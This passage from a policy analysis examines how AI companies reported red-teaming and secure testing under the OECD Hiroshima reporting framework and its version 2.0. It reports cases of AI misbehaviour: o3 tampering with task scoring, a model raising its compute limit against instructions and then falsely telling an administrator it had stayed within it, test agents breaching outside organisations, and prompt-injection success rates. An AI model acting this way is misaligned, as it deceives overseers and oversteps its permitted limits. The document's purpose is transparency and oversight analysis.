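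The third study, published by the Brookings Institution in January 2026, is the most critical of the answers. Bogen and colleagues read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who designed the framework, civil-society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They found that organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations "but rarely included metrics such as error rates or benchmark performance". Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish measures they had in place from those they were planning or piloting.

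"Rarely" could mean that two of the 24 submissions included such figures, or that six did. The 110 survey responses don't help here, because none of the survey questions mentions red-teaming. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey is better evidence of how little known the framework was, since about half of all respondents had heard of it but didn't know it in detail.

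Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services. Brookings says the donations did not influence the findings. Any bias would presumably have favoured those companies, which makes the complaint about missing metrics easier to believe.

### How both readings can be true

The OECD's account of sophisticated testing is compatible with the Brookings complaint about missing evidence. The OECD mostly recorded which practices organisations reported, while Bogen and colleagues also looked for evidence that the practices worked.

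Suppose two companies each run 10,000 automated attacks on their own chatbot before launch. One chatbot gives a dangerous answer 20 times (0.2%) and the other 2,000 times (20%). Both companies can truthfully report that they use automated adversarial testing, and the OECD would be right to list both as users of an advanced method. But a customer choosing between the chatbots would want to know the failure rates.

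The two studies seem to disagree more directly about numbers. The OECD reports that organisations combine quantitative metrics with expert judgement, while Bogen and colleagues found little quantitative evidence. KDDI's (2025) answer to question 1e shows how both findings can arise. The company wrote that it uses both quantitative and qualitative indicators to assess risk, but gave no figures. The OECD can count that answer as a use of metrics, even though it contains no quantitative evidence.

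The 13 submissions support the OECD's use of "many". Seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, AI21, Fujitsu and NTT) described existing attacks on AI models in their answers on testing, and Anthropic linked to an account of its assessments. The submissions also support the criticism, because none of the seven companies gave a success rate for those attacks.

A company that tests well can also submit a thin report. Bogen and colleagues observe that companies under intense public scrutiny may provide less detail on the form, despite having plenty of capacity to answer, and rely on documents they publish and control themselves. So even if the OECD is right that larger firms have more advanced methods, their submissions could be a poor place to learn about those methods.

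### Four kinds of weak answer

The weak answers in the submissions take four main forms:

- **Link-only answers.** More than 30 of the 39 answers from Anthropic only direct the reader to another page.
- **General assurances.** Asked how test results lead to action, Amazon wrote that testing provides "actionable insights", without naming one.
- **Repetition of an earlier answer.** For the same question, KDDI refers to test methods in a checklist mentioned under 2a. The answer to 2a refers back to 1a, which lists principles and guidelines but no test methods.
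- **Plans mixed with practice.** Preferred Networks wrote in one answer that it was considering red-teaming its language models, and in two others that it red-teams as necessary.

A link loses the least information, because a determined reader can follow it, but Bogen and colleagues warn that changes to the linked pages make it hard to compare one year's answer with the next. Repeating an earlier answer wastes time, and it loses information when the earlier answer was about something else. A general assurance gives the reader nothing to follow up.

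Mixing plans with practice is the most serious problem, because it can lead readers to believe a test has taken place when it hasn't. It is also easy to avoid, as KDDI showed when asked about labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. The company wrote that it was doing research but that "actual operational deployment has not yet taken place". A similar sentence about red-teaming would make clear to customers whether a company already does it or only plans to.

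Only two of these habits have published proportions. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the 24 submissions linked extensively to outside sources, and that about a third relied on cross-references to their own earlier answers. That is roughly eight submissions in each group, and some may be in both.

The proportions describe whole submissions, which cover topics from staff training to the UN's development goals, so they do not mean that a third of the answers on red-teaming were links. Some companies used links to add detail to an answer and others used them to replace it, so a submission with many links can still be full, as OpenAI's is.

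### Why did companies leave so much out?

The wording of the questions is the best-supported explanation for what was left out, because the companies' answers follow it quite closely. Most of the 13 organisations gave specific facts about timing and secure environments, which questions 1c and 2c cover. They were not asked who their internal testers are, and few volunteered anything specific. They were also not asked for their findings, and none reported them.

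Bogen and colleagues likewise note that many questions are phrased as "Does your organization do X?" and so do not draw out details. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured form.

Even people who knew the framework well could think a question asked for more than it did. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists "publicly disclosing detailed results of technical evaluations" among the technical requirements of section 3, but question 3a(iii) asks only which kinds of information a company's public documents include.

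The wording of the questions accounts best for what nearly every company left out, but it can't explain why the same questions produced several paragraphs from Microsoft and a single link from Anthropic. Companies could also have said more in the space for further comments at the end of each section, and Anthropic left all seven blank. Question 2b asks how testing leads to action, which is a natural place for an example, but no company gave one.

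Security and commercial secrecy explain some of the omissions. The OECD reported in its early review of the first 19 submissions that firms selling to other businesses often share information about their systems privately with clients. NTT, for instance, shares its test results this way. In such cases, the company has the information but has decided not to make it public.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack that still works. It is a weaker reason to withhold the attack success rate, since an attacker can't learn from a figure of 3% which attacks worked. It also can't explain why a company would omit a result from its submission that it has already published in a system card.

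Legal caution is a plausible reason for leaving out details, but there is little direct evidence for it. Under the disclaimer on the OECD's current list of reports, a company confirms that it has all the necessary internal authorisations and accepts responsibility for anything it discloses, even inadvertently. Nobody at the OECD will catch a mistake before publication. A lawyer who reads those terms might well replace "outside experts test every major model" with "we use outside experts where appropriate".

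Ema and colleagues report that companies had trouble getting internal approval, especially in Japan. But their slides describe the problem as difficulty convincing colleagues that transparency reporting matters, rather than a legal objection. None of the three studies reports that a lawyer removed a detail about red-teaming.

A shortage of staff and time affected some participants. The filing deadline fell close to the end of the Japanese financial year in March, a busy time for the people whose help the report writers needed. According to Ema and colleagues, some companies could mostly reorganise material they had already published, while others had to collect new data and write new documents. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller companies struggled to spare people for the work.

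However, a lack of staff is an unlikely reason for missing test results. Bogen and colleagues found that many smaller developers wrote detailed answers about risk assessment and testing, where they had technical strengths, and wrote less about governance. Larger firms with extensive public documents relied more on links. A company the size of Google or Amazon surely had the staff to copy one table from a technical report, so leaving it out reflects priorities more than capacity.

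The remaining possibility is that some companies had no red-teaming to report. Preferred Networks came close to saying so for its language models. KDDI is harder to judge, because it answered the question on testing by describing interviews about a checklist. Perhaps nobody at KDDI red-teams its AI systems, or perhaps a team does and the person who filled in the form did not know about it or did not think the question called for it. The second explanation is plausible, because Ema and colleagues report in the Tokyo slides that companies had sometimes not documented their internal practices, or had not done so in a form suitable for outsiders.

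Evidence from outside the form can help distinguish some of these explanations. If a company has published a red team's results elsewhere, it had a practice to report, and secrecy can't explain why it left those results out. If it gives results to customers under contract, it has a practice and prefers to keep the details private. An explicit "not yet" shows that the company had no practice to report for that system, unless it contradicts this elsewhere in its answers.

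If a company has done none of these things, secrecy, legal caution, overwork or a lack of any red-teaming could explain its silence about equally well. An interview could help, but the interviewers did not ask about testing in the published interviews, and the interviewees were anonymous, so readers could not have matched a reason to a company. Legal caution is especially hard to detect because it would show up in the changes between a draft and the final answer, and the OECD publishes only the final answer.

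## Can the red-teaming statements be checked, and have they held up?

Readers can check some of the statements against documents the companies published elsewhere. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards contain test results that are missing from their submissions, and Anthropic's also describes fixes. But the linked pages change, and new models soon replace the ones the companies tested. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents undermine what they had written about secure testing but don't clearly contradict it, because the companies had promised so little.

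### Where Anthropic's link leads

Anthropic answered question 1c, on how it tests, by referring readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Transparency Hub. In the archived version that was probably online at the time, Anthropic (2024) lists nine techniques that it "may employ". One is internal and external red-teaming for problems such as deception, jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and help with fraud. Another is testing by independent organisations, and Anthropic gives the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and METR as examples.

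A reader who follows the first link finds three names, but no model, date, number or result. Because the wording is "may employ", the reader also can't tell which techniques Anthropic used on any particular model.

The link for question 2c, on secure environments, is more useful. Anthropic wrote that it protects its models with two-party controls, which normally means nobody can access them alone. It runs its evaluations on its own infrastructure, while outside testers connect through an API with settings that prevent content from being stored.

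The results are in a second document, Anthropic's 43-page *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which the company linked under question 3a. It covers most of the eight-item checklist.

| Checklist item | Transparency Hub | System card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testers | Mentioned only | Named teams, one of which critiques the other's report |
| 2. External testers and their independence | Three organisations | More organisations and some of their tasks, but not their pay or right to publish |
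| 3. Methods | Nine possible techniques | Expert conversations, automated attacks and controlled trials |
| 4. Risks covered | Examples, such as deception and fraud | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, child safety, bias and others |
| 5. Timing | Before release and at "defined intervals" | Six versions of the model, including the final one |
| 6. Secure environment | Access controls and data settings | Almost nothing |
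| 7. Findings | None | Scores and success rates, with some weapons results withheld |
| 8. What was changed as a result | Nothing specific | Several fixes and the reasons for release |

Some findings are specific. In one test, Anthropic gave the model 176 tasks containing prompt injections, such as a pop-up telling it to download a suspicious file. Without extra protection, the model avoided 74% of the attacks. With further training and filters, it avoided 88%, so about 21 of the 176 still worked. Anthropic had made the attacks unusually difficult, and many did not yet exist outside the laboratory.

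The card also reports less favorable results. On one set of prompts, the new model refused harmless requests less often than its predecessor (12.5% of responses, down from 22.8%), but the share of responses that broke Anthropic's rules rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

In uplift trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Outside participants scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with a version that had no safeguards. No participant produced a plan free of critical errors. Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier version of the model and did not repeat them on the final one.

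The card would also have provided a good answer to question 2b, on how testing leads to action. Anthropic's experts found that an early version of the model was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. They passed the results to the training team, who changed later versions, and the released model performed about as well as previous models.

### What the system card leaves out

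The card names several outsiders, but their independence is uncertain. Experts from Deloitte, the consulting firm, spent three days questioning the model about biological weapons, with and without its safeguards. They concluded that it still made errors that would have prevented real-world success. But Deloitte also graded the uplift trials and helped build another biological test, so it was partly a supplier to Anthropic's testing programme. Anthropic did not disclose what it paid Deloitte or whether Deloitte could publish its own account.

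The UK and US institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release. Anthropic wrote that it drew on their analysis, but it did not report their findings. In the card, Anthropic mentions only giving METR a copy of its capability report for comment, though a reader of the hub would probably assume that METR had tested the model. METR may have done more than the card mentions.

Anthropic itself also tests for fewer weapons risks than the usual phrase "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" suggests. It ran its own tests for biological risks but no specific ones for the other three, relying instead on the two government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological ones. The nuclear agency gave Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish. This secrecy is probably wise for nuclear information, but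 it means outsiders cannot check the work.

The card shows that Anthropic had plenty of red-teaming to report in April 2025, but not that the testing was good. Because Anthropic wrote both the submission and the card, comparing them can reveal an inconsistency but can't confirm that either account is true.

### The page behind the link has changed

Anthropic has revised the hub at least twice since it filed. Archived copies include a version dated 28 August 2025, from Anthropic (2025), and one dated 23 July 2026, from Anthropic (2026). The entry on red-teaming is the same in all of them, but some of the text around it has changed:

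- In the version from around April 2025, Anthropic promised a model card or addendum "with each new model release". By August 2025, the promise covered each new model *family*, which could allow a smaller update to go without one.
- By August 2025, the section that answer 2c names, "Security During External Testing", had become "Cybersecurity During External Testing".
- By July 2026, Anthropic had added "when eligible" to its statement that external testers use settings that prevent the storage of content.

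The first change matters most. In its submission, Anthropic still says that it publishes a card or addendum "with each model release", while the page it refers readers to now makes a smaller promise. (The older page was itself inconsistent, because a passage on child safety already limited model cards to new families.)

The 2025 submission refers readers to a page that now discusses Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. Anthropic's April 2025 attestation that its answers were accurate can have covered only the text online then. Anthropic keeps PDF copies of older versions, so a reader can reconstruct the earlier answer, but has to know that the page changed and guess which copy applies. The "last updated" dates are an imperfect guide, since the copy stamped November 2024 describes a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025.

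The date of Anthropic's submission (Anthropic, 2025) is uncertain. The OECD's web page gives 15 April 2025, but an older PDF gives 22 April.

### OpenAI's results appeared a day later

OpenAI filed on 15 April 2025 and used GPT-4o and o1 as its examples of outside testing. The next day it released o3 and o4-mini, with a system card that is far more informative about what outside testers found.

In the card, OpenAI (2025) reports that METR worked on the models for 15 days. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, where the model had to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments.

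Apollo Research found examples of deception. In one test, a model had a limit of 100 units of computing credit and an instruction not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo still thought neither model was likely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

OpenAI also showed outside red-teamers anonymous answers from several models side by side and asked them to choose the least safe answer. They generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than o1. This test is useful for comparing models, but the model judged safest can still give many dangerous answers.

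METR's contribution is the best evidence in either company's card, because METR published its own full report and OpenAI linked to it. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's summary with that report. OpenAI also included METR's warning that testing a model only after training gives limited assurance about its safety. However, METR's access was incomplete because OpenAI shared only some of its internal results.

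OpenAI filed its form the day before it launched o3, so it was reasonable to leave that model out. But it already had other results to draw on, including those in the o1 system card it linked. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a research tool it had already released, also has a section on how outside red-teamers worked.

OpenAI gave a more specific answer that summer, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked companies more directly which organisations had tested a particular model and for which risks. OpenAI's response, included in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), reused much of the wording from its OECD submission, but it named the model, o3, and added Pattern Labs, a security company, to the list of testers.

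### How quickly does an answer go out of date?

Anthropic's hub lists the same three outside testers in 2026 as in the version from around April 2025, though the two government institutes among them have new names.

Test results go out of date much faster. In the tests for its 2025 system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy hacking challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. It did so poorly that Anthropic did not need to run the hardest set. About a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and web browser. A bank that relied on the 2025 documents in spring 2026 to judge what Anthropic's models could do to its computers would have been badly misinformed, even if the documents were accurate when Anthropic wrote them.

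The subjects of the tests have changed too. By February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered "a very wide range of potentially misaligned behaviors", with tests in unusual and extreme situations. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card had a few narrower tests of this kind and left its sabotage results for a later publication.

An annual report can describe a company's general procedures reasonably well for a year, but it is a poor way to describe results for the company's newest model, as OpenAI's submission showed within a day.

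### Secure testing and the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two of the companies that had answered question 2c, on secure test environments, disclosed serious failures.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

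OpenAI's 2025 answer to 2c first claimed that testing takes place "in environments which meet high security standards". An environment from which hundreds of agents can attack another company does not meet high security standards in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI then limited the claim to "certain types of testing" and wrote that it secures the environments according to its own internal standards. The measures it listed, such as restricted access and audit logs, mainly control what people do, and it did not claim that a model could not get out.

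OpenAI also listed security monitoring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. That is a poor result for the monitoring, although OpenAI had not promised to detect anything within a particular time.

Anthropic's 2025 answer was only a link to a page where the company wrote that it protects the security of its models' environment, "including during evaluations". The breaches are hard to reconcile with that sentence, but they fall outside the specific measures listed below it, which concern who can reach a model and whether anyone stores the content. The version of the page dated 23 July 2026, a week before Anthropic disclosed the breaches, contains the same assurance and was still online on 23 October.

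Both 2025 answers were also more than a year old by July 2026. They could have accurately described how the companies tested chatbots in April 2025 and still be no help in judging tests of agents that can operate computers and attack networks. In 2025, the obvious danger was that someone would steal an unreleased model or copy a dangerous answer. Only Microsoft, which described testing in an isolated virtual machine "whenever possible", wrote much about separating tests from other systems.

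Other developers gave readers even less information to check against an incident. Google said in 2025 that it tests on its own infrastructure, but that statement doesn't cover what a model can reach from there. Meta filed no report in the first round.

The OECD can delist an organisation whose conduct is inconsistent with its submission, but it would struggle to make that case from these answers. OpenAI could point to the words "certain types of testing", and Anthropic made no claim about secure testing on the form itself. Their second reports are a better guide to their current practice than the 2025 answers.

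### How does an outside panel grade external testing?

The Future of Life Institute provides the most direct outside comparison of the companies' testing. For its July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F in six areas. In risk assessment, which includes testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai failed.

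OpenAI came first in this area, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". But the institute also criticised leading companies' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, for sometimes lacking "genuinely independent audits". These judgements are compatible, because a company can invite many outside testers without having anyone independent check whether it follows its own rules.

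The risk assessment grades combine six indicators, three on internal and three on external testing, so they don't separately measure how independent the external testing was. Each panel member decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so a reader can't tell how much of OpenAI's C+ came from its outside testers. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, through their publications and a survey that five of the nine answered.

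The index reflects the institute's own agenda. It grades companies on their testing, but also on whether they endorsed a public statement on superintelligence and how they engage with proposed AI regulation. The panel is mostly academics but includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a panel with different priorities could reach different ones. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

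The index's nine companies include only three of the five largest developers in the first round, leaving out Microsoft and Amazon. Those three have the highest overall grades, but taking part in the Hiroshima framework is one of the index's 37 indicators.

The panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but it considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

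## What would produce fuller answers, and does version 2.0 ask for them?

The simplest way to get fuller answers would be to ask for the missing facts. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, does this in one important case, by asking whether independent outsiders red-team an organisation's AI. But it replaces most of the written answers on testing with tick boxes, and it still doesn't ask what the testers found.

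### What outside researchers proposed

Bogen and colleagues made the most detailed proposals. They want the OECD to set minimum expectations for each answer, or to add sub-questions where companies have been vague. They drafted seven sub-questions for the section on identifying risks, including whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has authority in high-risk situations. These would have improved several of the 2025 answers, but none is about test results.

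Their call for quantitative measures would help more. A company that now writes only that it tests for hidden instructions would also report how many of these attacks succeeded. Anthropic had published that result in its system card but left it off the form.

They also want the OECD to publish short examples of good answers, as participants in the 2024 pilot had requested. Examples would probably most help a small firm that has never written about red-teaming. But companies might copy the wording, so if the OECD's example mentioned "a diverse team of external experts", many submissions would soon mention one too.

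Bare links are easy to fix. Bogen and colleagues want companies to answer on the form itself, even if they have to copy and paste from another document, and to explain briefly what any link leads to. Pasting the text also preserves the answer as filed, since a linked page can change later.

They also propose that companies disclose any independent audits, which would let readers tell checked statements from unchecked ones. A company with no audit would only have to write "none".

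Improving the questions doesn't give companies any more reason to answer them well. Bogen and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and large deployers count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts or funding. This could achieve more than any rewording, because companies such as NTT already report test results to their customers.

The Tokyo researchers went further and drafted the scoring system that participants objected to in June 2025. In *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's website, the researchers also report a worry that rankings would reward companies for looking good instead of being open. They proposed a shared glossary and a stated audience for each report.

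A score could also mislead. A simple count of the checklist items would rank Hitachi above AI21, even though only AI21 described attacks on its models.

### A rewritten question 1c

Version 1 asked organisations to describe how they test, and most described a general procedure. The replacement below covers the whole checklist and asks about one real system.

> Choose the most capable AI system you released or substantially updated in the past 12 months, and name the version. If nobody red-teamed it, write "none" and explain why. Otherwise, answer each part in one or two sentences.
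>
> 1. How many employees attacked the system, what expertise did they have, and had any of them helped to build it?
> 2. Which outside people or organisations attacked it? Who paid them and chose their attacks, what access did they have, and could they publish without your approval?
> 3. Did people, programs or both carry out the attacks? Roughly how many attempts did they make, over how many hours, and what other tests did you run?
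> 4. Which of the code's seven groups of risks did the testers examine, and why did they leave out the others?
> 5. Which versions did the testers attack, and when? Has anyone attacked the system since its release?
> 6. Where did the tests take place, and how did you contain the system and its outputs?
> 7. For each risk, how many attempts succeeded, and how serious was the worst result? Leave out prompts, methods and dangerous outputs.
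> 8. What did you fix, and did the same attacks fail afterwards? Which problems remained at release, and did you delay, restrict or cancel the release because of the results?
>
> Mark anything you plan but have not yet done. If an independent auditor has confirmed any of these answers, say which and name the auditor. You may withhold a result that would help an attacker, but say that you have done so and whether a government body has seen it.

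The small company with the pesticide chatbot could answer like this:

> Two engineers who had built the chatbot attacked it by hand for two days in the week before launch. We also paid a freelance security consultant, who used the ordinary chat window and may not publish her findings. This was our only testing, and it covered only chemical risks, in an access-controlled cloud account. The testers found five ways to get dangerous answers, but we did not count their attempts. We blocked four but have not retested them, and we launched on schedule with the fifth still open. Nobody has attacked the chatbot since.

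That answer is under 100 words, and a customer who read it would know to ask about the fifth weakness. An attacker would learn that a weakness exists but not where it is. The answer to part 2 would be different if the university toxicologist had done the outside testing instead of the consultant, whereas the company's public announcement and its answers to version 1 would have been the same.

### The case against asking for more

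Bogen and colleagues reasonably warn that asking for too much detail may discourage small firms from taking part. They propose a separate, lighter form for organisations with little capacity, so that the OECD doesn't have to lower its expectations for everyone else.

The testing questions are a poor place to save effort, though, since smaller developers tended to answer them in more detail than the governance questions. The pesticide company could write its answer in perhaps half an hour. A company with hundreds of products would need much longer to describe them all, which is one reason to ask about a single system. But the company could then assign its best testers to that system and neglect the rest.

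Some results would help attackers even if the prompts were not published. If a company reported that 40% of attacks through email attachments worked and that it had not yet fixed the problem, criminals would know which method to try first. The rewritten question lets the company withhold that figure. A company could abuse this by calling every embarrassing result dangerous, but readers would at least see how often it withheld results.

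Numbers can also look more precise than they are. If a red team tries 100 attacks and they all fail, the system may still be unsafe, because one that is vulnerable to 3% of such attacks would pass that test about one time in 20. Results also depend on how hard the attacks are. Anthropic deliberately made its prompt injections hard, and a rival that used easy ones could report a better figure for a weaker product. Ranking companies by attack success rate would therefore put those that test thoroughly at a disadvantage. The figures are more useful for comparing one company's results before and after a fix, if it used the same attacks both times.

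The worry about participation is harder to assess because nobody has measured how many companies would leave. Bogen and colleagues expect some to resist any format that exposes gaps between them and their competitors. The loss would also depend on which companies left. Among the five largest developers, only OpenAI included the number of red-teamers in its report, while many other reports contained little information about testing. The OECD could easily find out how companies would respond by making the rewritten question optional for a year.

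### What version 2.0 asks about red-teaming

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39 in version 1, in the same seven sections. Most of the questions have follow-ups, so the new version is not obviously shorter. Organisations now give many of their answers by ticking options in a list.

Each organisation first states its role. Model developers train models, application developers build products on them, and deployers put those products to use. An organisation can choose more than one role, as a telecoms company that builds its own customer-service chatbot probably would. The OECD recommends each question for particular roles, and others may answer where relevant. It recommends the main red-teaming question for all three roles, but the question on secure testing only for model and application developers.

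| Version 1 question | Closest version 2.0 question | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1b: how the organisation identifies risks | 2: a list of 17 practices to tick | Red-teaming now appears by name, but most of the written answer has gone |
| 1c: how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development | 2, and 2.A on how it decides to deploy | The organisation describes the decision instead of the testing |
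| 1e: risk metrics and rewards for reporting flaws | 2 and 4: boxes for benchmarks, metrics, bug bounties and hiring red-teamers | More specific options, but no figures |
| 1f: independent outside expertise | 2: a box for independent third-party red-teaming | Separates testing from advice |
| 2b: how testing leads to action | 12: boxes for developing and testing fixes | No longer asks how test results lead to fixes |
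| 2c: when and how it uses secure test environments | 8: 15 security measures to tick, and 8A on who is responsible | Much more detail on how, nothing on when |
| 3a(iii): whether public documents include red-teaming results | 15.A: whether they include a summary of those results | Also asks for links |

The box for independent third-party red-teaming is the biggest improvement. In 2025, KDDI, ABEJA and Hitachi answered the question on outside expertise by describing their advisers. Version 2.0 has a separate box for consulting outsiders about types of risk, so describing an advisory board no longer answers the question about testing. A follow-up question asks whether any government AI safety institute took part. But the OECD still doesn't define "independent", or ask who the testers were, what access they had or whether they had the right to publish.

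Tick-boxes also make it harder to avoid the subject. Anthropic answered 1c in 2025 by sending readers to its website, which it can't do with a tick-box. An empty box is easier to notice than a missing sentence, so a reader could count how many organisations report third-party red-teaming and how many don't.

The OECD now defines internal red-teaming in a footnote, using a definition from computer security that describes imitating an adversary's attack "against an enterprise's security posture". This fits NEC, which used the term for conventional penetration tests, but it hardly fits a biologist who spends an afternoon trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot, because she isn't attacking the company's security. Another box on the list is for adversarial testing "to detect technical vulnerabilities", which doesn't obviously cover her work either. Two companies could therefore tick the same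 box for different kinds of test.

Version 2.0 also loses information that companies used to give about when they red-team. Question 2 covers practices "both before and after deployment", so a tick for red-teaming doesn't show whether it happens before deployment, after it, or both. Twelve of the 13 submissions compared earlier had included something specific about timing.

The best new question is 2.A, which requires a written answer on who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need and what safeguards must be in place. Independent external testing is listed as one example of evidence. A company could answer that a failed red-team exercise blocks a release unless the chief executive overrules it. The code itself has no such rule, so even a general answer would be useful. But the company wouldn't have to describe a real decision, so it could answer without revealing whether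 any test had ever stopped a launch.

Question 8, on secure testing, looks well timed, because the OECD published it about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Its 15 measures include isolation from outside networks, limits on internet access and switching off high-impact capabilities during tests. If a company ticked the box for internet restrictions and then let a test agent use the internet freely, its conduct would contradict its answer. OpenAI's vaguer 2025 answer made no claim that could be contradicted in this way.

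However, an organisation should tick the measures that apply to "any" of the AI technologies it develops or deploys, so one well-isolated test justifies a tick even if 50 others run on an ordinary network. The question on published red-teaming results has the same problem, because one system card for one product is enough to tick it.

Version 2.0 covers AI agents, which version 1 did not mention. Organisations can tick a box for identifying risks from agents that act on their own, and another for risks that arise when several agents interact. If they tick the second, the OECD asks how they monitor those interactions. Question 14.A lists controls such as sandboxing, human approval and logs of the agents' actions. The question also has a "Not currently implemented" box, which the list of testing practices lacks. Preferred Networks could have used such a box for red-teaming in 2025, when it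 was still considering tests of its language models.

The form also mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for the first time, as an example of a danger for which a company might set a capability threshold, but it doesn't ask whether anyone has tested for that danger.

Throughout the form, organisations can name the tools and metrics they use, either from the OECD's online catalogue or as additions to it. This serves the OECD's aim of peer learning fairly well. If Fujitsu listed its vulnerability scanner, for example, a smaller company could look it up. But organisations are asked only to name a metric, such as "attack success rate", and not to report the result, such as "12%".

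The OECD thus adopted the researchers' advice to distinguish between roles and mix structured questions with open ones. Its form has no model answers and does not ask which parts of a submission an auditor has checked. It mentions independent auditors only as people a company might collaborate or exchange reports with. The pesticide company could tick the boxes for internal and third-party red-teaming and leave the box for published results empty, and its ticks would again be the same whether it had hired the consultant or the toxicologist.

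These choices follow from the OECD's aim of attracting smaller firms. At the launch, the OECD also said the changes would extend the framework beyond large model developers. In a text from France's 2026 presidency, the G7 praised the revised framework and pointed to the growing number of companies taking part. Large developers were also involved in the revision; Microsoft said it had contributed to the informal task force behind version 2.0, according to IT Brief UK.

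### Who pledged, and who has filed since

The list of pledges that the OECD (2026) published with the new version contains 55 legible names, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere. Anthropic is not among them. Google may be on the list, because one row of the alphabetical table is missing a name between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear.

By 30 November 2026, 20 of the 55 had a second-round report on the OECD's public list. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere, NEC, Fujitsu and Criteo, an advertising technology company. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando were among the 35 that did not. Those 35 haven't necessarily broken their word, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

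Pledging was also a poor predictor of filing. At least 14 organisations, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, filed without appearing on the list of pledges. The remaining report is the unnamed American one, which is probably Google's.

The second round is broader than the first but still uneven. Ten reports came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. None came from Italy or the United Kingdom, as in the first round.

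The public list doesn't show which version of the form each organisation completed. Sixteen of the 35 reports, including Anthropic's, have a reporting period of April to June 2026, and version 2.0 came out only near the end of that period. A reader therefore has to open each report to see whether it answers the new questions about third-party red-teaming.

The OECD's web page on the framework still describes its analysis of the submissions received by 1 September 2026 as future work. The first review came out about five months after the first deadline, so a similar pace would put the next one in early 2027. Tick-boxes will make answers easier to count, but if the OECD reports that 60% of organisations use independent red-teaming, that figure will include those that did it once, for one product, with testers they chose themselves.

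### What binding rules demand on external testing

*How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes that G7 members require AI organisations to complete the currently voluntary reporting form, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. This would bring in developers that stayed away, such as Meta and xAI. A requirement alone would not improve the answers because, as the article also points out, nobody evaluates them.

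Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Hiroshima code lists red-teaming only as an example, so a developer can choose another method. But Article 55 doesn't require outsiders to do the testing, so the Hiroshima code goes further on independence, though only as voluntary guidance.

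The EU's code of practice for these models fills that gap. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as testing internally. Exceptions apply, for instance, if a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The Hiroshima code includes no commitment to use qualified evaluators and no duty to look for them. METR (2025) published a template for companies writing the safety framework that the EU code calls for. Its headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent external assessors are more specific than anything in the OECD's form.

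California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. It doesn't require outside tests or audits. The Hiroshima code only suggests publishing red-teaming results, and companies answering version 2.0 are asked only whether a summary exists. SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the OECD can only remove a company from a web page.

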